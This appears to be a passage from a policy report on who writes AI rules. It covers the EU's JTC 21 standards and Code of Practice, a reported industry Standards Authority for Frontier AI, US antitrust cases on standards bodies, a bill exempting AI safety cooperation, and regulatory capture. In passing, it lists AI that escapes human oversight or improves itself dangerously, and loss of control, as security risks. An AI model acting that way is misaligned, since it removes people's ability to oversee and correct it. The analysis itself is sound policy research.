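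ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risk to the organisation that uses it, whereas the AI Act deals with risk to people's health, safety and rights. Under the international definition of risk, one expert said, a company could have weighed people's rights against its own profit. JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where the act required. The Commission then ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for meeting the act's duty on quality management, so the companies did not get the text they reportedly wanted.

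According to the expert, nobody on SC 42 had challenged that definition of risk until JTC 21 compared it with the act. This suggests that committee membership matters, although JTC 21 also had a statute to check the text against, which may have mattered more. The expert also said that lobbying had often kept ISO/IEC standards to recommendations, which cost companies less than requirements.

The argument over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that companies wanted the delay, but they had no proof. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires evidence of intent, and a sincere dispute between two definitions of risk could have taken just as long. Small companies had reason to want the standard sooner, because they depend on it to learn what the law requires.

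JTC 21's working documents are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether clauses became weaker from one draft to the next, as they can with the public drafts of the Code of Practice. The Code's first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. By the third draft, in March 2025, large-scale discrimination was no longer on the core list of risks that providers had to assess, and the final version did not restore it to that list.

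The drafters weakened that clause while model providers had better access than the groups that wanted to keep it. But there was also a legal reason for the change, because the act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler systems can discriminate too. The drafts don't show which consideration persuaded the chairs.

Technical standards and the Code both leave many decisions to providers. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the planned standard on accuracy describes metrics and methods but sets no level at which a system is accurate enough to sell. Under the Code, providers choose the measures they consider appropriate and justify their choice. Companies benefit from that freedom, but a single accuracy threshold would also be hard to defend across uses as different as marking exams and reading X-rays.

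### The standards bodies' defence

CEN and CENELEC answered the Ombudsman's questions about secrecy mainly by pointing to their procedures. They publish every draft for comment, and their national members must formally vote on a standard before it passes. They also said that they had given the public more information about AI than was customary for other standards, through a website and a newsletter that the trade unions coordinate. The Commission adds that the small-business organisation chairs the working group on risk management and quality management.

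Consensus and national votes are the defence against dominance by one company. ISO defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition to important points from any significant interest, so a company can't win simply by sending the most people. In the final vote, a Google employee in Berlin is only one voice in deciding Germany's position.

These rules make it hard for one company to force a text through, but they are much less useful against an industry that mostly agrees. Industry has a majority on all three national committees in the table, and a multinational can argue the same case in each. A consensus rule also helps anyone who wants to block a requirement. Companies can delay a costly requirement by continuing to object, and consumer groups can do the same with a weak one, but companies can usually afford to keep objecting for longer.

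The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards bodies, expects no single interest group to hold more than a third of the seats on a committee for safety standards, or a majority on other committees. EU law requires standards bodies to encourage wide participation but sets no such cap. By Corporate Europe Observatory's figures, companies would make up more than a third of JTC 21 even without the consultants. However, the American rule counts sellers and users separately, and some of these companies may only buy AI, so JTC 21 might still meet it. Despite balance rules, American courts have heard several antitrust cases over standards that shut out a rival's product.

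Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to give standards committees the rules it applies to its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission refused because the rule would exclude every AI provider and deprive the committees of expertise they need. That is a reasonable objection to a ban, but not to Corporate Europe Observatory's more modest request to publish experts' affiliations and make consultants name the clients they represent. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. But they make their money by selling standards, and publishing a list of members would probably not reduce sales.

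In November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but Anjinho urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. The finding covers only the Commission's conduct, so it doesn't settle whether large companies dominate the committee.

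A month earlier the Commission had proposed a new law on standards. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the law is meant to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four and to clarify when the Commission may use common specifications. Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026) reports that the proposal also includes new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness. Small-business organisations welcomed the aims but want stronger representation, according to SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026).

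Shorter deadlines could worsen the imbalance, because volunteers and small organisations need more time than companies with full-time standards staff. Wider use of common specifications would shift drafting from the committee to officials, who answer to the public but would still need technical advice. In *Common Specifications*, Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) wants the Commission to use such specifications only in exceptional cases and with clearer safeguards for openness and participation.

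## What antitrust risk would an industry-run authority for frontier AI face?

The European Commission checks each JTC 21 standard against a statute before companies get any legal benefit from following it. The authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have no statute behind it and, according to news reports, no government supervisor. Its rules would be agreements among competitors, so ordinary antitrust law would apply to them. An agreement on how to test models carries little risk, but an agreement on when to release them could make the companies liable for three times the harm they caused.

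### From Hassabis's proposal to SAFA

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, posted a proposal on X for a US-led standards body modeled on FINRA. According to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), AI companies would fund the body, which would vet the most capable models before release. It could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous. Hassabis wanted independent technical experts to review the models and the federal government to oversee the body.

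Within a week, reporters learned that the Trump administration was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it. These details came from unnamed sources. On the record, a White House official said only that the administration was considering several proposals.

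AI companies had their own reasons to want a predictable regulator. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable two models, and OpenAI had made significant changes to a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. A body that let industry help set standards would have spared them some of these surprises, whether or not it improved safety.

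The White House plan then stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese-language account, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who both sit on Trump's science advisory council. The White House reportedly then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more. Both accounts summarise the same article, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources, so they don't corroborate each other.

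The three companies were already talking by early September, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, published on 24 September. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for a slowdown in AI development and for an antitrust exemption that would let rivals coordinate it. Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Those two statements are on the record, but the name SAFA, the list of functions and the timetable come from The Information's unnamed sources.

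Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had by then accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a blog post on 13 September he accepted that AI needs guardrails, but said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with these labs, so Gomez has an interest in the outcome. Lawyers use "cartel" for competitors who agree to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Common testing standards don't fit that description, but a joint slowdown comes much closer.

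### What SAFA would do

SAFA's planned work, as 李 describes it, has four parts:

- supporting outside tests of models before release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out how companies should carry out safety commitments they have already made voluntarily;
- certifying independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests some models, but some members doubted it had the resources to keep up.

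The group had also not settled who could join. SAFA would set the thresholds that decide which models need an assessment. The planners did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and run. SAFA's standards could still apply to those developers later if their models became capable enough, so they might have to follow rules that their competitors wrote without them. Some people in the industry worried that SAFA would become a barrier to entry.

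SAFA's enforcement powers were also unclear, although the companies modeled it on FINRA. Federal law requires brokers to join a body like FINRA, but no law would require developers to join SAFA. Its strongest sanctions would therefore be publicity, expulsion and any joint punishment its members agreed to impose on companies that broke the rules. Antitrust law is particularly strict about such joint punishment.

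People considered for SAFA's leadership included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so even an expert with government experience may have a tie to one of SAFA's founders. The planners had not yet formally approached some of these people.

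The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but by early December there was no public sign that they had. Meanwhile, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House task force known as the Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. If many developers need an auditor at once, a body that certifies auditors could quickly become important even if nobody has to join it.

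### Three Supreme Court cases on safety and standards

Courts condemn some agreements under the Sherman Act, such as price-fixing among rivals, without examining their effects. They judge most others, including most technical standards, under the *rule of reason*, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. If a standard lets customers compare products they couldn't otherwise judge, that counts in its favour. Courts are much less willing to count a benefit to society that comes from reducing competition.

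That limit comes from *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that price competition would push engineers into cheap work that made bridges and buildings less safe. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. It reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a defendant cannot argue that "competition itself is unreasonable" in its industry. It added that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

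Safety can still matter in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that a professional body may have ethical rules that help competition work. It also noted in a footnote that earlier decisions had allowed restrictions on selling a hazardous product when they did not harm competition. The engineers lost because their safety argument depended on stopping customers from comparing prices. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Court likewise refused to give college sports special treatment for their social value.

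*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) decided who is liable when a volunteer abuses a standards body's authority. The society published a boiler safety code that 46 states had adopted into law. McDonnell & Miller had long dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. Hydrolevel, a small rival, won an important customer with a device that waited briefly before cutting the fuel.

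A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He helped draft a letter asking the society whether a device with a time delay was acceptable. The subcommittee's chairman, who had helped plan the letter, wrote the reply, and a society employee signed it. The reply suggested that a delay might be unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to turn customers against Hydrolevel.

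The society argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Supreme Court held it liable anyway, by six votes to three, because the volunteers had acted with its apparent authority. Customers took the letter seriously because it came from the society. The Court also reasoned that liability would push standards bodies to stop such abuse, which they are well placed to do. Like the North Carolina dental board's letters to teeth whiteners, the society's letter caused harm even though it was not binding.

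*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a 1980 vote by the National Fire Protection Association on whether to approve plastic conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, as an alternative to steel. The association publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt. Steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic. Allied Tube alone brought 155, including employees who had nothing to do with electrical products and a sales director's wife. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

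The association found that the steel companies had got around its rules without breaking them. A jury found that the companies had unreasonably restrained trade. In the Supreme Court, Allied Tube argued that competitors may lobby the government together, and that this principle applied because governments would adopt the code. The Court rejected the argument by seven votes to two, because the association was a private body whose members included competitors, and those competitors had used their votes to decide the standard. The Court did not re-examine the jury's finding of harm.

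According to the opinion, private safety standards can help competition when they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure keeps members with a financial interest from biasing the result. If SAFA's founders held all the votes from the start, they would not need to recruit anyone to win. On that reasoning, even if nobody cheats, a body controlled by the industry's largest competitors starts in a weak position.

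### A test method, a certificate and a delay

Suppose SAFA publishes a *shared test method* for measuring how much a model helps an attacker break into computer networks. Any developer may use it, and each decides alone whether and when to release its model. This is the safest of the three rules because it gives customers information without restricting their choices or those of developers. Small companies may also benefit, since they would not have to design their own tests. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a federal appeals court ruled that an association that evaluates products does not break the law merely by failing to approve one, if it doesn't force anyone to follow its opinion.

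A test method can still favour the companies that write it. For example, a test might assume that the developer can watch every user and cut off suspicious ones, which works for a model that runs on the developer's own computers. Open-source models would fail that test, however safe they were in other ways. If an engineer from one lab answered questions on SAFA's behalf about a rival's results, that would be very close to what happened in *Hydrolevel*. SAFA could reduce these risks by publishing the method and the reasons for it, and by having people with no stake in any developer interpret it. Its meetings should also avoid release dates and prices, which the companies don't need to discuss to agree on a test.

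A *costly certificate* that rivals need in order to sell is riskier. Suppose an audit and certificate cost $5 million. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion a year, and a quarter of revenue for a start-up that earns $20 million. The same safety rule could ruin a newcomer while barely affecting the founders. High cost doesn't make a certificate illegal, and a bank doesn't break the law if it decides on its own to buy only certified models.

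The risk rises sharply if SAFA's members agree to shut out uncertified companies. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a maker of gas burners alleged that a trade association had denied it a seal of approval in tests that its competitors influenced, and that utilities in the association refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The Supreme Court held that this, if true, would violate the Sherman Act. The comparison is plausible because Google sells cloud computing as well as AI models. If SAFA's members agreed to deny cloud services to uncertified developers, a court could treat the agreement as a boycott.

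The founders could defend a certificate as a way to inform customers who can't judge a model's safety themselves. They could not argue that customers should never have the choice of an uncertified model, because *Professional Engineers* rules out that defence. The defence would be stronger if several auditors could grant the certificate, fees rose with a company's size, developers could prove safety in other ways, and an independent panel heard appeals.

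An agreement to delay releases would carry the most antitrust risk of any rule. Rivals would be limiting what they sell and how fast they improve it, which competition is supposed to prevent. They would argue that racing to release models is dangerous, which is nearly the argument engineers made against price competition in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The companies could add that far more is at stake with AI than with badly designed bridges, and they may be right, but courts can't weigh that under the 1978 decision.

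The Justice Department's 1969 case against American carmakers is an awkward precedent. It accused them of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled without a trial. The carmakers' alleged agreement made the public less safe, whereas the AI companies say theirs would make it safer. But both are agreements among rivals to slow a technology down, and enforcers can't always tell in advance whether such an agreement will make the public safer.

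Letting independent experts decide, as Hassabis proposed, would help reduce bias but would not remove the antitrust risk, because companies that agree to obey a panel have still made an agreement with one another. A rule against releasing a model until it passes a published test carries less antitrust risk than a shared six-month pause, because each company could release its own model as soon as it passed. A court might judge the test rule under the rule of reason, although a test that no model could pass would amount to a pause.

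Any company may slow down by itself. Sam Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would do so, and that commitment is lawful if OpenAI made it independently. In a conspiracy case, it is usually hard to prove that companies acted by agreement. With SAFA it would be easy, because a rule its members adopted together would be written evidence of the agreement.

Private plaintiffs have already accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming their paying subscribers, in a lawsuit on 21 September, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The chief executives had publicly supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, but shared public support is weak evidence of a secret deal. The plaintiffs would also have to show how the slowdown had harmed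 subscribers. Still, the suit shows that SAFA would face a risk of private antitrust suits even if federal enforcers left it alone.

### Ways to get legal protection

State-action immunity, which shields restraints that a state itself has chosen, would not help a body that no state supervises. Encouragement from the White House would not help much either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies said that federal officials had known about their scheme to support prices. The Supreme Court replied that officials who "winked at them or tacitly approved them" could not grant immunity. A White House request that the three labs agree on standards first might make federal prosecutors reluctant to bring a case, but it would not bind a court or a private plaintiff. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September has the same weakness.

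**A federal law that overrides antitrust.** Courts sometimes find that Congress has displaced antitrust law by giving a regulator control over the conduct in question. Two cases about the New York Stock Exchange show when this applies. In *Silver* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a Dallas dealer's firms, without giving him reasons or a hearing. The exchange was not immune, because the SEC had no power to review that decision. In *Gordon* (1975), the exchange's fixed commissions were immune because the SEC had direct authority over them and had supervised them for years.

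Hassabis's version of the authority, with federal oversight, could in time have gained that kind of immunity, but SAFA, as reported in September, could not. The stalled executive order would probably not have been enough on its own to confer it, because a president can't repeal the Sherman Act and the SEC would need statutory authority over AI companies.

Three bills in Congress would let a new Commerce Department regulator block dangerous models. Two of them, the MONITOR and FRONTIER acts, rely on independent organisations to verify safety. If one passed, the regulator would decide whether to hold back a model, and companies that obeyed would face far less antitrust risk than companies that had agreed on the delay themselves. Auditors certified by SAFA might then do some of the verifying.

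The Defense Production Act already offers a narrower route. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose, and officials must take part in the meetings. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate pandemic supplies. It could in theory do the same for a severe AI threat, but only if the administration were willing to sponsor the agreement, and Trump has called warnings about AI risks "hoaxes".

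In 2004, Congress softened the consequences of *Hydrolevel* with the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act. The act requires courts to judge a qualifying body's standards work under the rule of reason. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of starting the work is liable only for actual damages, not triple damages, on what it has disclosed. The act also covers using a standard to check whether products conform, so it could protect certification as well as test methods.

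To qualify, a body must have open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. SAFA might not meet those conditions if three companies ran it and the developers they compete with had no say. The act also doesn't cover participants, so a company that takes part in an illegal standard and stands to benefit from it still faces triple damages. The act therefore protects an honest standards body from its volunteers' misconduct better than it protects the companies that send them. This gives the founders a reason to balance interests within SAFA, but the act wouldn't protect them if they failed to do so.

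The act excludes agreements that fix prices or divide markets. A joint delay in releases would also be hard to describe as developing a standard. The act would therefore be most useful to SAFA where its antitrust risk is already lowest.

**Review letters.** A company or group can describe a plan to the Justice Department's antitrust division and ask whether the division would sue. The division publishes its answer, called a business review letter, which states its present intentions on the facts given. The FTC's advisory opinions work in much the same way. Neither binds a private plaintiff or a state attorney general, and the government can change its position. In 2015 the division reviewed the patent policy of IEEE, an engineering standards body, and in 2020, under different leadership, it issued a supplement that criticised how people had read the first letter.

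A review letter would probably be worth having for a shared test method, because it would make SAFA write down its procedures and expose them to public criticism. It is a poor basis for a joint delay, because subscribers could sue no matter how favorable the letter was.

Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, thinks that companies have more room to coordinate than the public debate suggests. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. This seems right for testing and sharing information about threats, but much less convincing for a slowdown, the subject that made the exemption controversial.

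### The dispute over an exemption

The campaign for an antitrust exemption began before SAFA was publicly known. House Rules Committee (2026) documents include a proposed 18 June amendment that would have protected cooperation on AI risks. On 23 July, senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors for a companion House bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. No exemption appears to have become law by early December.

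The sponsors present their bill mainly as a defence against China. Foreign companies have used fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models, and the sponsors say AI developers have no clear legal basis for responding jointly. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) lists supporters including Google, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Gail Slater, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division in 2025 and considers the exemption well crafted. Sunny Gandhi of the campaign group Encode AI argues that companies that can share information about threats without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent".

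The text goes further than the press release suggests. U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect two kinds of cooperation:

- exchanging information or help about defined AI security risks, in good faith and for security purposes only;
- agreeing to delay or limit the release, development, training or use of AI, if the only purpose is to reduce those risks and the companies notify the Justice Department first.

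The defined risks include theft by hostile states, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, loss of control over critical infrastructure, and AI that escapes human oversight or improves itself dangerously. The companies would bear the burden of proving that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of what they did served any other purpose. That is a real obstacle for a company that would also profit from a rival's delay.

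Other parts of the bill are weaker. The sponsors say that it explicitly prohibits price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts, but the clause that lists them limits only the protection for sharing information, not the protection for agreements to delay. The protection for delays also isn't confined to the signatories' own models, so companies could try to use it for an agreement to keep a competitor's model off their cloud services. A court might well find that such an agreement had a commercial purpose, but the bill doesn't settle the question.

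The companies would have to notify the Justice Department of a delay, but they would not need its approval. The notice would stay secret, so customers and competitors might not know that an agreement existed. A court could stop the agreement at the attorney general's request if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the attorney general showed that the agreement would probably increase AI security risks overall. Showing harm to competition would not be enough to stop it. A state that merely received notices from its dental board would not be supervising the board under the Supreme Court's test, and this bill requires little more of the Justice Department.

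Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, defend the bill as a way to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. A company's lawyers may well advise against a useful conversation with a rival if a mistake could lead to triple damages, even when the conversation is probably legal. The size of this effect is unknown because nobody can easily count the conversations that never happened.

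Amodei's call in September turned a fairly technical bill into a political fight because it made a deliberate slowdown central to the argument. On 15 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want an antitrust exemption and new regulation at the same time. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Ferguson saw the regulations as barriers to entry that would protect established companies. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. His argument is essentially Stigler's, that an industry will ask the state to keep newcomers out.

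The companies took their request to federal regulators as well as Congress. The administration responded that the companies were trying to protect their own position, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics on the left agreed. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and proposes another structure for safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Neither the FTC nor the Justice Department appears to have published a review letter or formal guidance on AI safety cooperation since then.

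In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust specialists whether safety cooperation needed special protection, and published their answers without names in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance or prompt review letters. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that letting agencies weigh safety against competition would conflict with *Professional Engineers* and invite every industry to claim that its own cause deserved the same treatment. The panel is small and the Chamber chose it, but its members had no obvious reason to want the AI companies to lose.

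Agency guidance could settle the antitrust questions about most of what SAFA is reported to be planning, including shared tests, incident reports and fair certification. It could not make a joint slowdown lawful, because an agency can decline to sue but cannot overturn Supreme Court rulings. Amodei is therefore right that the companies need new law for a slowdown. Ferguson's suspicion is also reasonable, because the companies that would agree to slow down would gain most from newcomers having to slow down too. A law that let a public agency order a delay, after hearing the companies' evidence, would meet the safety concern without letting competitors decide how fast their own market moves.

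## How far does the licensing record carry over to AI?

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, suspects that AI companies want rules that keep newcomers out, like those many licensing boards have produced. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed experts who mostly feared that companies would instead get rules too weak to protect the public, or no rules at all. Either could happen. Frontier AI differs from a licensed occupation in the size of its firms, who is harmed, who has the knowledge and how much the firms agree with one another. Some of these differences raise the risk of capture and others lower it.

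### A few large firms instead of many small practitioners

A state may have thousands of dentists, and each gains only a little from a rule that closes whitening kiosks. They need an association to act together, which helps explain why licensing laws so often followed the founding of one. Frontier developers can act together without an association because, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out, only a few companies can train a frontier model. They can easily agree on a position, and each gets a large share of any benefit it brings.

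Members of the two kinds of body also differ in their independence. A dentist on a licensing board runs a practice and votes as they see fit, while an engineer from an AI company has an employer who can choose them for the seat, brief them and replace them. That control makes the seat more useful to the company.

But a small industry is easier to watch. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that the law can keep track of frontier development without a huge increase in government capacity, because so few firms do it. Tennessee's boards waited for complaints partly because they couldn't inspect every licensee. A regulator with ten developers to oversee could visit all of them. On balance, concentration probably raises the risk of capture, since the companies are already organised and most of the outside inspectors don't exist yet.

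### Harm to people who never bought anything

Licensing mostly harms customers, who pay more, and would-be practitioners, who can't get in. At least some of them know they are being harmed, and a company that a board shuts out can sue, as Teladoc did in Texas. Weak AI rules could harm people who have never used the product. For example, a criminal could use a model to break into a hospital's network. Licensing has some cases like this, such as the Tennessee doctor whose false Covid notes endangered anyone his buyers met, but in AI they could be the main problem.

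People in that position can't switch to a safer supplier, and they may never learn which model played a part. Officials may not learn either. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes two incidents that came to light in 2026. One involved RubyGems, which distributes code for the Ruby programming language, and the other was a breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI did not report the first, and has not said whether it reported the second to the EU's AI Office. According to LawAI, unclear law may be part of the reason. A body that relied on complaints would miss more in AI than medical boards do in medicine.

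Antitrust law is also less useful for AI oversight. It stopped the North Carolina dentists because they had shut out competitors. If an industry body writes a lenient safety standard, every developer may compete as hard as before, and nobody has an obvious antitrust claim.

The risk of capture is lower in AI in one respect, because an AI disaster could damage every developer, whereas a dentist loses little when another dentist injures a patient. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares such a disaster to Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant. Developers therefore have a shared interest in some minimum of safety. The same paper treats this as a collective action problem, though, because each company bears the expense of its own caution but shares the benefit with the rivals it is racing for customers. This problem justifies common rules, but it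 gives little reason to trust the companies to make them strict.

### Scarce knowledge that ages quickly

A state that wants to check its dental board's work can ask a retired dentist, a professor of dentistry or a dentist from a neighboring state. Far fewer people outside the AI companies know how a frontier model behaves before release. The law professor Kevin Frazier argues, in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026), that existing government systems are not suited to detecting frontier risks or judging whether the labs' safeguards are good enough. On some questions, a company's employee may be the only person present who knows whether the answer is right.

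Expertise includes both industry experience and knowledge of the published evidence, and outsiders lack only the first. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 public comments on 40 requests from US federal agencies about AI. After adjusting for comment length, they found that universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as individual businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses.

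Citations don't show whether a comment was right or changed a rule, and the researchers left out more than 10,000 very short comments. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that only companies understand the subject. Outsiders do lack private information about particular models, such as internal test results. A regulator can get that by requiring reports and conducting inspections, without giving anyone from industry a vote.

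Governments can also build their own expertise. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) suggests that Britain keep its AI Security Institute as a separate source of knowledge inside government. The institute would inform an independent regulator while still working with the companies. Ball, who doubts that a government regulator would work well, accepts that the British and American institutes have hired able people.

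The speed of AI progress has mixed effects on capture risk. Ball estimates that algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much a developer can get from the same computing power, improves by about 400 per cent a year. A technical rule written to suit today's leading developers may therefore matter less in three years, whereas states rarely repeal a licensing law. But a body that has to keep rewriting its rules needs current expertise each time, which gives practitioners more chances to shape them. Dickinson adds that the procedures for changing a regulation have become so burdensome that American agencies often avoid them, so an obsolete rule can remain in force.

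### Companies that want different things

North Carolina's dentists broadly agreed about the kiosks, but AI companies agree about much less. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which its main American rivals signed, and Cohere's chief executive called the group behind the planned frontier authority a "cartel". Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that companies pressed for a broad open-source exemption from the EU's AI Act. They also said that Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the French start-up Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company.

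Such disagreement lowers the risk if the rivals sit on the same body. A developer of open models has the knowledge and the motive to explain why a test unfairly fails those models, and public members can learn a lot from the argument. This protection is lost if only like-minded companies have seats, which is roughly how the planned authority would start.

Companies that disagree about one rule may also share an interest in having few rules. The interviewees said that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues add, citing press reports, that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

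### Too costly for rivals or too weak for members

Costly rules can entrench the big labs because only they can afford to comply, as *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) notes. A rule that applies to any model above a fixed level of capability or computing power covers only the leaders at first, but as the technology gets cheaper it also reaches smaller firms that may be unable to comply. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes avoiding this by regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating particular models.

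Only three of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues touched on using regulation against competitors. In early 2024, one expert thought this was not yet a goal because developers had not managed to commercialise their products, but they since have. Another said that barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. This is a better argument, but it applies to companies that want to build a frontier model from scratch and has little bearing on the many that adapt open models or sell something smaller.

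*Rules that are too weak for members* may look respectable because members follow them. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into regulation. The companies would avoid new spending, while competitors would have to match those practices. Such a rule would be weak for members but costly for rivals, much as licensing boards have been lenient with colleagues and strict with outsiders.

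Different evidence would reveal each problem:

| Where to look | Signs that rules cost rivals too much | Signs that rules are too weak for members |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Members reject a cheaper method that independent testers find equally safe | Requirements turn into recommendations after members object |
| Compliance | The cost takes a far larger share of a small firm's revenue | Members comply without changing anything |
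| Decisions | Outsiders fail, or wait longer, with results similar to members' | Hardly any member ever fails, and exemptions fit members' products |
| Outcomes | Fewer developers enter, and incidents don't fall | Serious incidents involve models that passed |

Each sign also has an innocent explanation. Members may comply without changing anything because their practices were already good. To tell capture from the innocent explanation, someone without a stake has to state beforehand how safe is safe enough, which is the first step in Carpenter and Moss's test. Setting that standard will be hard, since the interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

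### What researchers have measured

Wei and colleagues interviewed people from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States, in January and February 2024. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9. Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured.

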